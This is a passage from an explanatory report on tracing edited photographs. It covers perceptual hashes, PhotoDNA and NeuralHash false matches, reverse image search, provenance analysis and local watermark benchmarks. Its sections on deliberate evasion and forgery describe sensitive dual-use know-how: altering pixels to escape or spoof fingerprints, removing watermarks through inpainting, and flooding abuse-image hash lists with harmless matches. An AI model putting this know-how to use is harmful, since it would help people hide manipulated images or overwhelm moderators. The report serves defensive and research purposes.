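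3. It marked every pixel whose difference exceeded a cut-off. The team chose the cut-off so that it would wrongly mark 1% of the pixels in unedited originals that had gone through the same compression, shrinking or cropping.

Half of the 500 originals were used to set the cut-offs, and the other half supplied 3,000 edited pictures for testing. SIFT aligned 95.6% of these pictures, and the networks aligned 99.0%.

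Blurred subtraction was the simplest map and worked best. With SIFT alignment it reached an F1 of 0.75, against 0.65 for the fused map, 0.64 for LPIPS, 0.57 for SSIM and 0.53 for the DINOv2 patches. Subtraction would have reached 0.83 if the cut-off had been chosen using the correct answers, so some of its errors come from the cut-off. PDQ on tiles scored only 0.04, because compression alone flips the hash bits of such small tiles. On cropped pictures, the fused map scored 0.74 with the networks' alignment and 0.62 with SIFT's.

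The researchers give scores for three of the six kinds of edit. Replaced text was easiest to mark, with an F1 of 0.93, followed by recolouring at 0.84. Learned inpainting was hardest, at 0.56. They explain that a good fill of a plain background changes few pixels, so subtracting the edited photograph from the original shows little difference. Failing to mark those pixels matters much more if the fill removed a person than if it replaced blank wall with blank wall. But a removed person is still in the original, so the subtraction should show a large difference.

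Small edits are also harder to mark cleanly. If software finds every altered pixel but wrongly marks 1% of the others, its F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2a}{2a+0.01(1-a)},$$

where $a$ is the edited share of the frame. That is 0.99 for an edit covering 25% of the frame, 0.89 for 4% and 0.67 for 1%. A new word on a distant banner would come back surrounded by about as many false marks as true ones.

All these scores are for cases where the software already has the right original. The researchers then counted a picture as a complete failure if its original did not come first in the lookup.

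| Method for finding the original | Original ranked first, 3,000 test pictures | F1 for marking the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original supplied | – | 0.75 |
| SSCD | 97.6% | 0.73 |
| DINOv2-S | 92.7% | 0.69 |
| PDQ | 70.7% | 0.53 |
| ISCC | 49.3% | 0.35 |

The scores fall roughly in proportion to the failed lookups. They would fall further if the lookup also had to pass the threshold, and would fall most for the largest edits, which are otherwise the easiest to mark.

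The forensic programs that Mareen and colleagues tested lost most of their accuracy when an editor had redrawn the whole frame. Subtracting the original from such an edit would still show that the mayor's face had changed. The cut-off would need to be reset, however, because a complete redraw slightly changes every pixel, and a cut-off that allows only for compression might mark the stonework as changed too. Kazempourradi and colleagues did not test this case.

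### Inpainted pictures that still match

In *Robust Hashing Meets Inpainting*, Steinebach and Yannikos (2025) of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology tested four perceptual hashes (Blockhash, rHash, ISCC and Microsoft's PhotoDNA) on pictures altered by inpainting. Their concern is that an inpainted picture can still match its original. They conclude that the hashes struggle to reveal inpainted changes but react too strongly to trivial ones such as cropping. The abstract gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often either problem occurred or how the four hashes compare.

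Platforms use PhotoDNA to recognise known child sexual abuse material. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs its likely steps. The software converts the picture to grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels. It divides the result into 36 overlapping blocks of 6 by 6 pixels and records how strongly the brightness rises and falls in each block, horizontally and vertically. This gives four values per block, or 144 in total, each between 0 and 255. Two pictures match if the Euclidean distance between their lists of values is small enough.

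A face covering 4% of the frame is about five pixels wide in the 26-pixel-wide image. Depending on its position, it overlaps roughly four to nine of the 36 blocks, which hold 16 to 36 of the 144 values. No official threshold is known, but earlier researchers recommended a distance of 150 to 175. To reach 150, 16 values would have to change by about 38 each, or 36 values by 25 each. Tears on a face this small are very unlikely to change the values that much.

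Trimming a picture's border affects every block. Steinebach tested this on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, each 400 pixels on its longer side. Matching a picture that had lost one row and one column of pixels required a threshold between 125 and 150, and matching one that had lost nine of each required a threshold between 225 and 250. So with a threshold of 150, trimming nine pixels from the top and left of a picture would usually prevent a match, but a picture in which someone's facial expression had been changed would still match.

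One warning Steinebach and Yannikos draw from this behaviour is that altered content still matches, which is how the newspaper could be named as the source of the edited picture of the mayor in tears. The same tolerance helps someone who only wants to find the original, provided that a person or a program then compares the two images.

The other warning is about harmless pictures that match a list of illegal ones. A platform that blocks known illegal pictures keeps a list of their hashes. Someone could inpaint over the illegal part of a listed picture until only a harmless room remains, then post the result widely. If the room still matches the list, each copy produces an alert. Steinebach and Yannikos describe this as a denial-of-service attack, since moderators would be busy with harmless pictures. They also name "strike inflation", which presumably means running up violations on the accounts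 of people who share the harmless version. The matches would be accurate in that the room does come from the listed picture, so a stricter threshold wouldn't help unless it were so strict that it also missed ordinary copies.

Both studies tested ISCC, and their results seem to conflict. Steinebach and Yannikos found it too tolerant of inpainting, while Kazempourradi and colleagues found that it failed to match half of their edited pictures to the originals. Cropping and border trimming could explain the difference, because ISCC may fail to match a picture whose margins have changed but still match one that someone has painted over in the middle. Scores by edit type and processing step would show whether this is the reason, but neither the benchmark's text nor the abstract gives them.

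### Deliberate evasion and forgery

Someone who knows which fingerprint a registry uses can alter the face in a picture and also adjust the pixels to change the fingerprint. Kazempourradi and colleagues simulated this attack on 100 registered pictures per test. Their software adjusted the pixels step by step, always in the direction that changed the fingerprint most, and kept each pixel within a set number of grey levels, out of 255, of its original value.

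Changes limited to two levels, which nobody would notice, let all the pictures escape both SSCD and DINOv2-S. PDQ missed 22% of the pictures at two levels, 56% at four and 97% at eight. When the changes were crafted against a group of neural networks without using PDQ, it missed none of the pictures at eight levels. A registry that stores both a hash and a learned fingerprint should therefore be harder to evade, although the researchers didn't try an attack on both at once.

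They also ran the attack in reverse, altering an unrelated picture to match a registered one. Someone might do this to attach a newspaper's credentials to a photograph that the newspaper never took. Under SSCD, 60% of the unrelated pictures became the top match for their chosen target when changes were limited to four grey levels, and 97% did at eight levels. The attack succeeded for 36% of the pictures under DINOv2-S at eight levels, and for only 6% under PDQ even at sixteen, where the damage starts to be visible. SSCD is the most reliable of the four at finding edited originals and also the easiest to fool. The researchers attribute both to its score changing smoothly with the pixels.

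### False matches among faces

The false matches described so far came from catalogues or deliberate attacks. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for accidental matches among ordinary photographs by hashing 202,599 celebrity portraits with PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. NeuralHash is a 96-bit neural hash that Apple designed in 2021 to recognise known abuse images in its photo storage. Apple withdrew that plan after criticism, but the code remains on its devices.

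If NeuralHash's 96 bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, it would take about $2^{48}$ pictures, or 280 trillion, for two different ones to share a code. Among the portraits, it took about 70,000. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found out why by checking how often each bit was a 1. For pictures without people, every bit was a 1 between 35 and 65% of the time. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and many bits were correlated with one another. The code therefore carries much less information about a face than its length suggests. In an equally large set of pictures without people, neither NeuralHash nor PhotoDNA produced any false matches.

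To estimate what would happen in larger collections, they asked how long a perfectly random code would have to be to produce the same number of false matches. If a share $q/N$ of $N$ pictures has the same code as some different picture, the equivalent length $n'$ satisfies

$$\frac{q}{N}=1-\left(1-2^{-n'}\right)^{N-1}.$$

NeuralHash's 96 bits had 30.7 effective bits on unblurred faces. PhotoDNA's 144 values take up 1,152 bits but had 34.2 effective bits at a threshold of 150 and 29.2 at 175. Once the number of effective bits, $n'$, is known, the formula gives the expected share for any $N$.

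| | NeuralHash, identical codes | PhotoDNA, distance up to 150 | PhotoDNA, distance up to 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches among 202,599 portraits | 12 | 1 | 32 |
| Missed matches among near-identical portraits | 64.7% | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| Estimated share with a false match, 10 million portraits | 0.55% | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| Estimated share with a false match, 100 million portraits | 5.5% | 0.5% | 16% |

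Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use. The estimates for larger collections are less certain. The column for a distance of 150 is based on a single false match among about 20 billion pairs, so the true rate could be several times higher or many times lower. The column for 175 is much more reliable because it is based on 32 false matches. The formula also closely predicted the number of collisions observed among blurred portraits, where there were enough to compare.

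Most of the portraits show a face from the front with little else in the frame, and more than 70% show white people. A newspaper's head shots look much like that. The courthouse picture looks different, so its real risk may be closer to the rate for pictures without people than to the rate for portraits.

The figures for missed matches should be read with more caution. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted 4,629 pictures that ought to match another one, including both versions of the same photograph with different filters and separate photographs of a person in a very close pose. A registry meant to identify one particular photograph should not match the separate ones. For NeuralHash, they also counted only identical codes as matches, whereas Apple's design allows small differences. Accepting those differences would reduce the misses and add false matches.

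Under Apple's plan, its engineers said, an account would need about 30 matching pictures before anyone reviewed it, so an occasional false match would not trigger a review on its own. A lookup for the crying mayor starts with one picture, so a single false match is enough to point to the wrong source.

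## Reverse image search for edited and composite pictures

If the newspaper never registered the calm photograph of the mayor, a checker has to search the open web, where nobody has removed near-copies or set a match threshold for news pictures. If the stranger pasted in tears from the funeral photograph, the checker also has to find that photograph to trace the picture fully, and it is much harder to find than the one of the mayor.

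### From the upload to the results page

TinEye, a search engine for finding copies of pictures, computes a fingerprint of the uploaded picture and compares it with the fingerprints of the billions of pictures in its index. It ignores file names and metadata. TinEye states that it finds cropped, recoloured, resized, slightly rotated or heavily edited copies, but does not usually return different pictures of the same people or objects.

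Google describes another approach for Lens, its visual search tool, which compares the objects in a picture with other images and ranks those images by similarity and relevance. The results can include Google's information about the objects, similar images, and websites with the picture or one like it. Uploading the picture of the crying mayor might therefore return the calm photograph, a portrait of her from last year and several views of the courthouse. *Google Images "See Exact Matches" Helps You Find Who Stole Your Images* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2024) notes an option that narrows the results to copies of the picture itself.

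The order of the results matters because the calm photograph may be one of hundreds. TinEye shows the best match first by default, so if the crying version has spread widely, copies of it will probably fill the top places. Sorting by "Most Changed" would put heavily altered versions first and the calm photograph towards the end, since it differs only in the face. Sorting by "Oldest" is more promising, provided that TinEye's crawler found the newspaper's page before it found the fake. Google's *Learn more about an image* describes a similar aid, an estimate of when Google first found the picture or a visually similar one, but that date could belong to a picture another photographer took on the same steps.

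Finally, a person has to compare the pictures. TinEye lets the user flip between the upload and a result, which would make the tears appear and disappear. According to Snopes' *A Guide To Performing Reverse Image Searches*, it is up to readers to decide whether someone has edited a picture.

A search can accept much weaker matches if a person reviews the results. In one experiment, Kazempourradi and colleagues accepted far weaker fingerprint matches than usual, as long as 12 distinctive points also lined up. DINOv2-S then found 79% of the altered pictures instead of 61%, but it also returned a wrong match for 16% of the unregistered pictures instead of 0.7%. That error rate is too high for a service that attaches sources automatically, but a person can quickly dismiss most wrong candidates.

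Reverse search is simplest when nobody has altered the picture. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a search that traced a supposed scene from the 2026 war to a photograph that Reuters uploaded in 2023.

### When the original is only part of the picture

Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested queries in which a registered picture fills only part of the image. They pasted each of 2,000 registered product photographs at half size onto an unrelated photograph and looked up the result. In a second test, they placed the photographs in a screenshot template. The best method, which won a 2021 copy-detection contest called the Image Similarity Challenge, ranked the right original first for 58% of the pasted pictures and 18% of the screenshots. The best method that a company could freely deploy did so for 21% and 4%, and every perceptual hash scored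 zero.

The hashes fail because their bits depend on position and scale. In an average hash, shrinking a picture and moving it to one side puts its parts in different cells. In PDQ, halving a picture's size doubles the frequency of its wave patterns, and the surrounding photograph adds wave patterns of its own.

A neural fingerprint tolerates changes of scale and position better, but it still has to describe the whole frame with one list of numbers. A toy model gives a sense of the difficulty. Suppose that the fingerprint of a composite is an average of the fingerprints of its two parts, weighted by area, and that the parts are unrelated. If the registered picture fills a share $a$ of the frame, the similarity between the composite and the registered picture is

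$$s=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+(1-a)^2}}.$$

If a pasted picture fills a quarter of the frame, $s$ is 0.32, while the composite's similarity to the surrounding photograph is 0.95. Real networks do not average so simply, and the contest winner's training probably made it more sensitive to pasted pictures, but an unrelated photograph in a large registry could easily score higher than 0.32.

Finding the funeral photograph that the mayor's tearful face came from is harder still. The overlay tests put a complete registered picture inside the query, whereas the stranger took only a face from the photograph. If the face fills 4% of both pictures and they share nothing else, the same model gives a similarity of about 0.002, which no threshold could separate from chance.

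### Matching small parts

Local features avoid the averaging. Software picks out many distinctive points in a picture, such as corners and blobs, and describes the area around each one separately. SURF, a widely used method, describes each area with 64 numbers. For each point in the query, the search finds the most similar points in the index and adds a vote for each picture they came from. Matches on the stonework add votes for the courthouse photograph, and matches on the face add votes for the funeral photograph. Votes from accidental matches are scattered over many pictures. The software can then check whether the matched points are arranged consistently in both pictures.

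A small region still needs enough points to collect votes. If the software picks 5,000 points spread evenly over the frame, about 200 land on a face covering 4% of it, compared with only 20 if it picks 500. Points are rarely spread evenly, and carved stone yields many more than a smooth cheek. In *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale*, Moreira, Bharati and colleagues (2018) addressed this by choosing the 2,500 strongest points first, then adding 2,500 weaker ones, skipping any that overlapped a point already chosen.

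Storing 5,000 points per picture, with 64 numbers each, takes 320,000 numbers, compared with 512 for SSCD. For a million pictures, Moreira and colleagues had to index about five billion points, in compressed form.

Another possibility is to compare pictures in pairs. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) distinguishes descriptors, which turn each picture into numbers that a search can compare, from matchers, which examine two pictures together and decide whether one is a copy. The paper's method records where each pixel of an original ends up in two edited copies, so it can trace which pixels the copies share. A matcher must run once for every pair, so it suits a shortlist from an earlier search better than a web index, and it can't recover an original that the search missed.

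A third approach is to hash objects separately. Steinebach, Berwanger and Liu (2023), in *Image Hashing Robust Against Cropping and Rotation*, split a picture into segments, rotated each one to a standard position and hashed it. They report results comparable to those of much more complex methods. This approach should work well for a whole figure cut out of one photograph and pasted into another. It would help with the mayor's face only if the segmentation separated her face from her body.

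### Searching for the host, then the donor

Much of the research on composites comes from image provenance analysis, which tries to find every picture related to a query and work out which came from which. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a good deal of it through its Media Forensics programme (MediFor). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplied test collections under the name Nimble Challenge, which contain manipulated pictures, their sources and many unrelated pictures as distractors.

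Pinto, Moreira and colleagues (2017), in *Provenance Filtering for Multimedia Phylogeny*, searched in two rounds:

1. A search with SURF points from the whole query finds the most likely host.
2. The software aligns the host with the query, using the 25 best point matches, and subtracts one from the other. After some cleaning, the difference becomes a mask of the regions that changed.
3. A second search uses only points inside the mask, sampled more densely, to look for donors.

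For the crying mayor, the first round should return the calm photograph and the mask should cover her face. The mask shows the checker where the picture changed, even if the second round finds nothing. In one of the researchers' examples, it marks where an editor removed a bird, an edit that has no donor. The method depends on the first round finding the right host, though, because subtracting a frame taken a metre to the left would probably mark much of the scene.

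The team mixed two Nimble collections with a million other pictures and measured how often the search returned the right sources in its top ten results.

| Collection | Composite queries | Hosts found, first round | Hosts found, second round | Donors found, first round | Donors found, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimble 2016 | 288 | 99.7% | 100% | 63.0% | 67.7% |
| Nimble 2017 | 16 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 25.5% | 25.5% |

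Hosts were easy to find because they share most of the query's content. The second round improved donor results by less than five percentage points in the 2016 collection and not at all in the 2017 one, where the composites were more realistic and the pasted parts smaller. The 2017 percentages are rough because there were only 16 queries, so one missed host changes the score by about six percentage points. The large-scale tests also used only about 500 feature points per picture, which leaves few for a small region.

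If someone uses generative inpainting to add tears to a face in a photograph, there is no donor photograph for a reverse image search to find. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the face is original. It also doesn't distinguish a generated face from one pasted in from a photograph that the search engine missed.

### Recovering the whole family of pictures

Moreira and colleagues continued the search beyond two rounds. Their software set aside near-duplicates of the query and used the remaining results as new queries. This can find pictures that share nothing with the query, such as a picture used to make a donor that was itself a composite. *Beyond Pixels* (2018), a follow-up that adds file metadata, describes the search as finding mainly hosts first, then donors, then indirectly related pictures.

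Moreira and colleagues ran 65 queries from the Nimble dataset on a collection that included more than a million unrelated pictures. With 2,000 points per picture, the top 50 results included 71.3% of the related pictures on average. Using 5,000 points raised this to 87.6%, and spreading them out raised it to 88.2%. Repeating the search raised it to 90.7% but took four times as long.

These scores count hosts and donors together. If the collection holds twelve near-duplicates of a query and its host, plus one donor, a search that misses only the donor still scores 92%. So the gap between the 90.7% score and Pinto and colleagues' 25.5% isn't evidence that small donors had become easy to find.

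The next step is to join the pictures into a family tree, with arrows from source to copy. The software counted matching points to decide which pictures belonged together. To guess the direction of each arrow, it transformed each picture of a pair to resemble the other and measured how much information the two then shared. The F1 score was 0.85 for the pictures in the tree and 0.35 for the arrows.

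Results were much worse on 184 trees from Photoshop Battles, a Reddit forum where users compete to alter a photograph. Even when the researchers supplied the right pictures, the best score for arrows was 0.04. Some of the linked pictures share no pixels and are connected only by a joke, such as a stranger's resemblance to someone in the parent picture. Finding both the calm and the crying mayor is therefore not enough to show which picture came first, and a dated page in the newspaper's archive is better evidence than the pixels.

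Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis*, used compression traces to infer which of two images was edited from the other. An edited JPEG has usually been compressed twice, once before the edit and once when the editor saved it, while its source has been compressed once. A network trained on these traces scored 0.26 for arrows on the Reddit trees, against 0.08 for their rerun of Moreira and colleagues' method. The network had trained on other trees from the same collections. A platform that recompresses every upload would make the source and the edit harder to tell apart, because the source would then also carry two sets of traces.

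Lai and colleagues also store the relationships they have already established between pictures, so a search that finds one picture in a family also returns its known relatives, however different they look. They tested this with SURF points and with the contest-winning whole-picture fingerprint that did best in the overlay tests. The table shows the average share of related pictures found in the top 100.

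| Collection | Pictures | SURF points | SURF points, stored links | Whole-picture fingerprint | Whole-picture fingerprint, stored links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST 2017 | 110,075 | 74.8% | 88.9% | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| NIST 2018 | 18,897 | 87.4% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Reddit | 9,959 | 58.9% | 64.3% | 42.4% | 45.9% |

Without stored links, the fingerprint found more relatives than SURF in the NIST collections and fewer on Reddit. It probably did worse on Reddit because users there often cut a figure out of a photograph and place it in a new scene, so two related pictures share only a small part. Stored links helped in every collection, but they help find a new picture's donor only if the database already contains a known relative of that donor.

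The complete system, which uses the fingerprint, took an average of 3.0 seconds per analysis with ten million pictures, while the older approach took 12 minutes. TinEye's index is at least a hundred times larger, and no provenance study has tested donor retrieval at that scale.

### What is known about the public search engines

No published study appears to have tested Google Lens, TinEye, Bing and Yandex on the same set of partly edited photographs with known originals. TinEye makes the clearest claims about edited copies. Its help pages acknowledge that Google has a larger index but say that TinEye's matches are better, with fewer false positives, though they give no figures. Google's descriptions of Lens mention similar images and similar versions but do not promise to find an edited photograph's original. Microsoft and Yandex do not seem to have made a specific claim.

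Existing comparisons of reverse image search engines don't test local edits separately. Zhu and DeCusatis, in *Comparison of Neural Networks for Reverse Image Searching*, tested Google, Bing and Yandex on 24 pictures, grouped into plain scenes, cluttered scenes and people. *Finding copies of an image* tested TinEye, Google and Yandex on copies of known pictures and found large differences in how many copies they returned and how precise the results were.

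Practitioners rate the search engines differently. FotoForensics' *Similar Picture Search* calls TinEye exceptional at finding variations of a picture, and recommends Bing for finding pictures with similar shapes and identifying well-known people. In an older guide quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Comparison of Bing, Google, and Yandex Reverse Image Search Engines*, Aric Toler of the investigative group Bellingcat ranked Yandex far ahead of the others and described TinEye as a tool for exact duplicates. Google and its rivals have changed since then, so his ranking is mostly of historical interest.

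Testing these services is hard because outsiders don't know what is in an index. According to TinEye's guide, the service doesn't index social media sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn, and an empty result means that the picture is not in its index. But a fingerprint that failed to match would produce the same empty page. A fair test would involve uploading the untouched originals first, then edited versions of only those the engine found, so that any failures in the second round would be due to the edit.

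Without such a test, checkers can get some guidance from the research. An engine built to find copies should usually match the picture of the crying mayor to the calm photograph, if it has crawled that photograph, because 96% of the frame is the same. The funeral photograph is much less likely to appear. A checker can imitate Pinto and colleagues' second round by cropping the picture to the face and uploading only the crop. In a photograph 1,024 pixels square, the crop would be about 205 pixels wide. An engine that looks for similar objects might return dozens of other portraits of the mayor, and the checker would have to pick out the one with the same tears.

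### Chatbots that search from a description

Many people now ask a chatbot about a photograph instead of running a reverse image search. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes a test of seven chatbots on ten news photographs by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers asked whether each photograph was real and where, when and by whom it was taken. Only 14 of 280 answers had the location, date and photographer all correct. The best model, GPT-5, got all three right just over a quarter of the time.

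All ten photographs were authentic, unaltered and widely published, so the test doesn't measure how chatbots handle partial edits, but it does show how their searches differed from an image engine's. Most of the models described the picture in words and then searched the web for those words. One confused a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco with a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because "partially collapsed ceiling" fitted both. Another mistook a flood in Valencia for one in Venice because someone in the picture wore a "Venice Beach" shirt. Google's image search found exact copies of the Valencia photograph.

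A partial edit could make this worse because it often changes the detail a description would mention first. If an edit added tears to a photo of a mayor leaving a courthouse, a search for a mayor crying outside a courthouse would lead away from the newspaper's story about a mayor who walked out calmly.

Every chatbot also labelled at least one of the real photographs as AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. GPT-5's stated reason for one of these errors was that it had found no copy in reputable news outlets, although a Reuters photographer had taken the picture. The same reasoning would lead a chatbot to label the whole courthouse scene as AI-generated, because no reputable outlet published the version with the tears.

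GPT-5 did better partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search and returned links to pages that contained the photograph. Newer models have since replaced those in the test, so the error rates are out of date. A chatbot that matches pixels would have the same strengths and limits as the image index it uses. One that searches from a description of the picture can miss even an unaltered original.

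## Laboratory tests of watermarks

When a reverse search fails, a checker may still be able to read a watermark that the newspaper embedded in the calm photograph before publishing it. Whether the watermark survives the edit to the mayor's face depends on how the software spread it across the picture and on what the editing tool did to the other 96% of the pixels.

### Writing and reading a mark

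Kazempourradi and colleagues trace whole-image watermarks back to a spread-spectrum method from 1997, and a simplified version shows the principle. To store one bit, the software uses a secret key to generate a pattern $w$ that gives each of the picture's $N$ pixels a value of +1 or −1. It adds the pattern to the photograph $x$ at a low strength $\alpha$ for a 1 and subtracts it for a 0. To read the bit, the detector multiplies the received picture by the same pattern, pixel by pixel, and averages the result:

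$$c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,(x_i\pm\alpha w_i)=\pm\alpha+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i x_i .$$

The pattern is unrelated to the scene, so the last term is small. If the detector first subtracts the average brightness, that term is typically about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the pixels. For a photograph 1,024 pixels square with a $\sigma$ of 50 grey levels, that is about 0.05, so a pattern one grey level strong is 20 times as strong as the noise. Pasting a new face over 4% of the frame lowers the signal from 1 to 0.96, which makes no practical difference. But if the whole picture moves by one pixel, every +1 and −1 multiplies the wrong pixel and the signal disappears.

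Current systems use neural networks to choose the pattern. An encoder network takes the photograph and the payload and produces a residual $r$, a faint layer of changes added to the picture. A decoder network takes the marked picture and returns the payload bits. The two networks are trained together so that the decoder recovers the bits correctly and the changes stay invisible, usually with compression, blurring and similar damage applied to the marked picture before decoding. TrustMark and PixelSeal work this way over the whole frame.

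A local watermark keeps the residual only inside a chosen region $M$:

$$x_w = x + M\,r .$$

The mark then covers fewer pixels. Its strength relative to the noise shrinks with the square root of the area, so in the simplified version above, a pattern that fills only 4% of the frame is about 4 times as strong as the noise instead of 20. That figure is for a single bit, and a real payload has dozens.

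In the Watermark Anything Model (WAM), the decoder scores each pixel for whether it carries a mark and predicts each of the 32 payload bits there. Combining the predictions from high-scoring pixels yields the payload, and one picture can hold several payloads in different places. MaskWM, which carries 64 bits, is trained with random masks. Its encoder learns to write only inside a given region, and a separate module finds that region before the decoder reads the bits.

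A photo agency could put a local mark on the mayor's whole figure, so that a cut-out of her pasted into another scene would still be traceable to the agency. A whole-image mark makes more sense for the courthouse photograph, since a mark confined to her face would be lost if the face were removed.

### Five methods and 55 transformations

Yao and colleagues compared WAM and MaskWM with three whole-image methods that they adapted to local use: PixelSeal, TrustMark and OmniGuard. Five of the benchmark's seven authors work for Garandor, a company in Edinburgh, but other groups developed all the watermarks tested.

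The team took 200 pictures from each of four collections. COCO and SA-1B come with outlines of the objects in each picture, so the watermark could follow a real object. For DIV2K and MIRFLICKR, the team generated rectangles and irregular shapes instead. The marked region covered 9 to 15% of the picture on average, depending on the collection. All pictures were 512 pixels square.

For PixelSeal, the team marked the whole picture, then kept only the changes inside the region. TrustMark marked a rectangle, and OmniGuard kept its payload inside the region. All three methods therefore ran without most of their usual signal. Their scores measure how well they work on a small region and give little evidence of how they would perform for a newspaper that marks its whole frame.

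Each marked picture then went through 55 transformations. Of these, 32 change pixel values without moving anything, such as blurring or JPEG compression, and 16 move the pixels, such as cropping, rotating or flipping. Five edit the picture regardless of where the mark is, and two replace the marked region itself. The decoder received only the result, without the original picture or the outline of the region.

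### The evidence score

The share of correct bits is a poor way to compare payloads of different lengths, so the benchmark converts it into an evidence score, $-\log_{10} p$, where $p$ is the probability that coin tosses would match the payload at least as well. The researchers use a score of 3, a probability of one in a thousand, as their reference level. The coin-toss formula gives the number of correct bits each payload needs to reach 3 and the highest score it can reach. The last column shows the average score the researchers measured on pictures left unaltered after marking.

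| Method | Payload bits | Correct bits for a score of 3 | Highest possible score | Average score, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskWM | 64 | 45 (70%) | 19.3 | 17.1 |
| PixelSeal | 256 | 154 (60%) | 77.1 | 6.7 |
| WAM | 32 | 26 (81%) | 9.6 | 3.4 |

WAM's results varied widely from picture to picture. It recovered 70% of its bits on average, or about 22 of 32, but a picture with 22 correct bits scores only 1.6. The average score was 3.4, which is possible only if some pictures decoded very well and others hardly at all.

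A score of 3 is enough for a checker who already has a candidate payload and tests a single picture. A blind lookup among ten million registered payloads would need a score of 9 to keep the risk of a false match at 1%. Only MaskWM's average is high enough, and the margin is comfortable only when the picture is undamaged.

### Processing, size and visibility

MaskWM withstood the 32 changes to pixel values well, averaging between 11.5 and 15.3 in each of the five groups of changes. PixelSeal averaged between 3.8 and 5.5 in four groups and 2.2 under added noise. WAM, TrustMark and OmniGuard averaged below 3 in every group.

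Moving the pixels did more harm. MaskWM scored 12.4 after a horizontal flip but less than 0.5 after a vertical one. It also scored less than 0.5 when an image was compressed as a JPEG, cropped to 71% of each side and then darkened to half its brightness. Apart from the strong darkening, this is close to what happens when someone saves, crops and reposts a picture.

The team also tested SyncSeal, an add-on that embeds a second hidden signal over the whole frame. Software uses that signal to estimate any rotation, cropping or stretching and reverse it before decoding. SyncSeal raised MaskWM's average for geometric changes from 5.1 to 10.9 but did not help with vertical flips. It worsened PixelSeal's results, even on unaltered pictures, perhaps because the second signal interferes with the first.

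Robustness increased with the size of the marked region, as the square-root argument suggests. The researchers grouped the COCO pictures by the area of the mark and averaged the scores over all transformations. MaskWM scored 3.8 when the region covered less than 3% of the frame and 9.7 when it covered 40 to 85%. PixelSeal went from 0.4 to 27.4. Those last figures are the benchmark's best hint about a newspaper's case, where a long payload spread over most of the frame should be far more robust than any of these methods is on a single object.

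The stronger marks are also easier to see. The tests measured visibility by PSNR, a logarithmic scale on which higher means closer to the original. MaskWM's 49.5 dB corresponds to a typical change of 0.9 grey levels over the whole picture, and WAM's 62.5 dB to 0.2. The marked region fills about a ninth of the frame on average, so the change inside it is roughly three times as large, or about 2.5 levels for MaskWM. Adding SyncSeal to MaskWM brings the change to about 2 levels across the whole picture, which a photo editor might reject in a clear sky.

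### Splicing, inpainting and inpainting with the background restored

The benchmark's three most informative tests for partial edits differ in what happens outside the edited region, which the team chose at random. In the first test, they pasted in part of another picture. In the second, they used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to inpaint a rectangle with sides between 5 and 50% of the frame's. In the third, they repeated the second test and then copied the original watermarked pixels back everywhere outside the rectangle.

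| Edit | Pixels outside the edit | MaskWM's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Splicing | Unchanged | 8.8 to 16.0, depending on overlap with the mark |
| Inpainting | Redrawn by the generator | Near 0 |
| Inpainting, background restored | Redrawn, then replaced by the originals | 14.6 to 17.5 |

Inpainting brought all five methods below 3, but restoring the background brought MaskWM, PixelSeal and WAM back above 3. Both versions contain the same kind of generated patch, so the loss must come from the generator's changes to the rest of the frame.

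MaskWM averaged 0.45 when the edit touched the watermarked region and 0.35 when it didn't, so distance from the edit did not protect the watermark. If the edited patch itself had caused the low scores, they should have risen as the patch moved away.

This happens because a latent diffusion model passes the picture through an encoder and a decoder. For a picture 512 pixels square, Stable Diffusion's encoder typically turns 786,432 colour values into a grid of 16,384 numbers, a 48th as many. This step loses a faint watermark, just as it loses sensor noise. The decoder then rebuilds a plausible wall without the mark. Pasting the original pixels back restores both the mark and the wall's grain.

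A plainer background helps only slightly. The researchers took pictures in which the edit barely touched the mark and sorted them by the density of edges in the marked region. MaskWM scored 1.5 in the smoothest fifth and 0.4 in the busiest, both too low to be useful. Watermark designers usually prefer busy areas because texture hides the changes, but MaskWM did worse there in this test.

An attacker can exploit this without knowing anything about the watermark. Someone could use an inpainting tool to remove a speck of dust from a corner of the newspaper's photograph and get back a picture without the payload. The researchers note that several of their ordinary transformations amount to removal attacks, and that an attacker who tuned an edit against one particular watermark could probably do better.

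Watermarks on stolen objects survive or fail in the same way. In one test, the generator kept the marked region in place and painted a new scene around it, and the team did not restore the region's pixels afterwards. No method reached a score of 3. In another test, the team shrank the whole marked picture onto a larger canvas and had the generator fill the space around it. MaskWM scored less than 0.5 with or without SyncSeal. The mayor's watermark is much more likely to survive if a stranger cuts her out and pastes her unchanged into another photograph than if a generator blends her into a new scene.

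When an edit replaced the marked region itself, every method scored below 1, as it should. The maps that show where a mark lies were less reliable. The team compared each map with the true region by intersection over union, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. On unaltered pictures, MaskWM reached 0.90 and WAM 0.29. After inpainting replaced the whole marked region, MaskWM still reached 0.78 and WAM rose to 0.91, although the payload was read no better than chance. The researchers conclude that a map can remain informative when the payload is lost. But no marked pixels were left in that region, so the networks may be responding to the difference between the patch and its surroundings. Without a readable payload, such a map is weak evidence that the newspaper's mark was ever there.

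### Marks that survive a complete redraw

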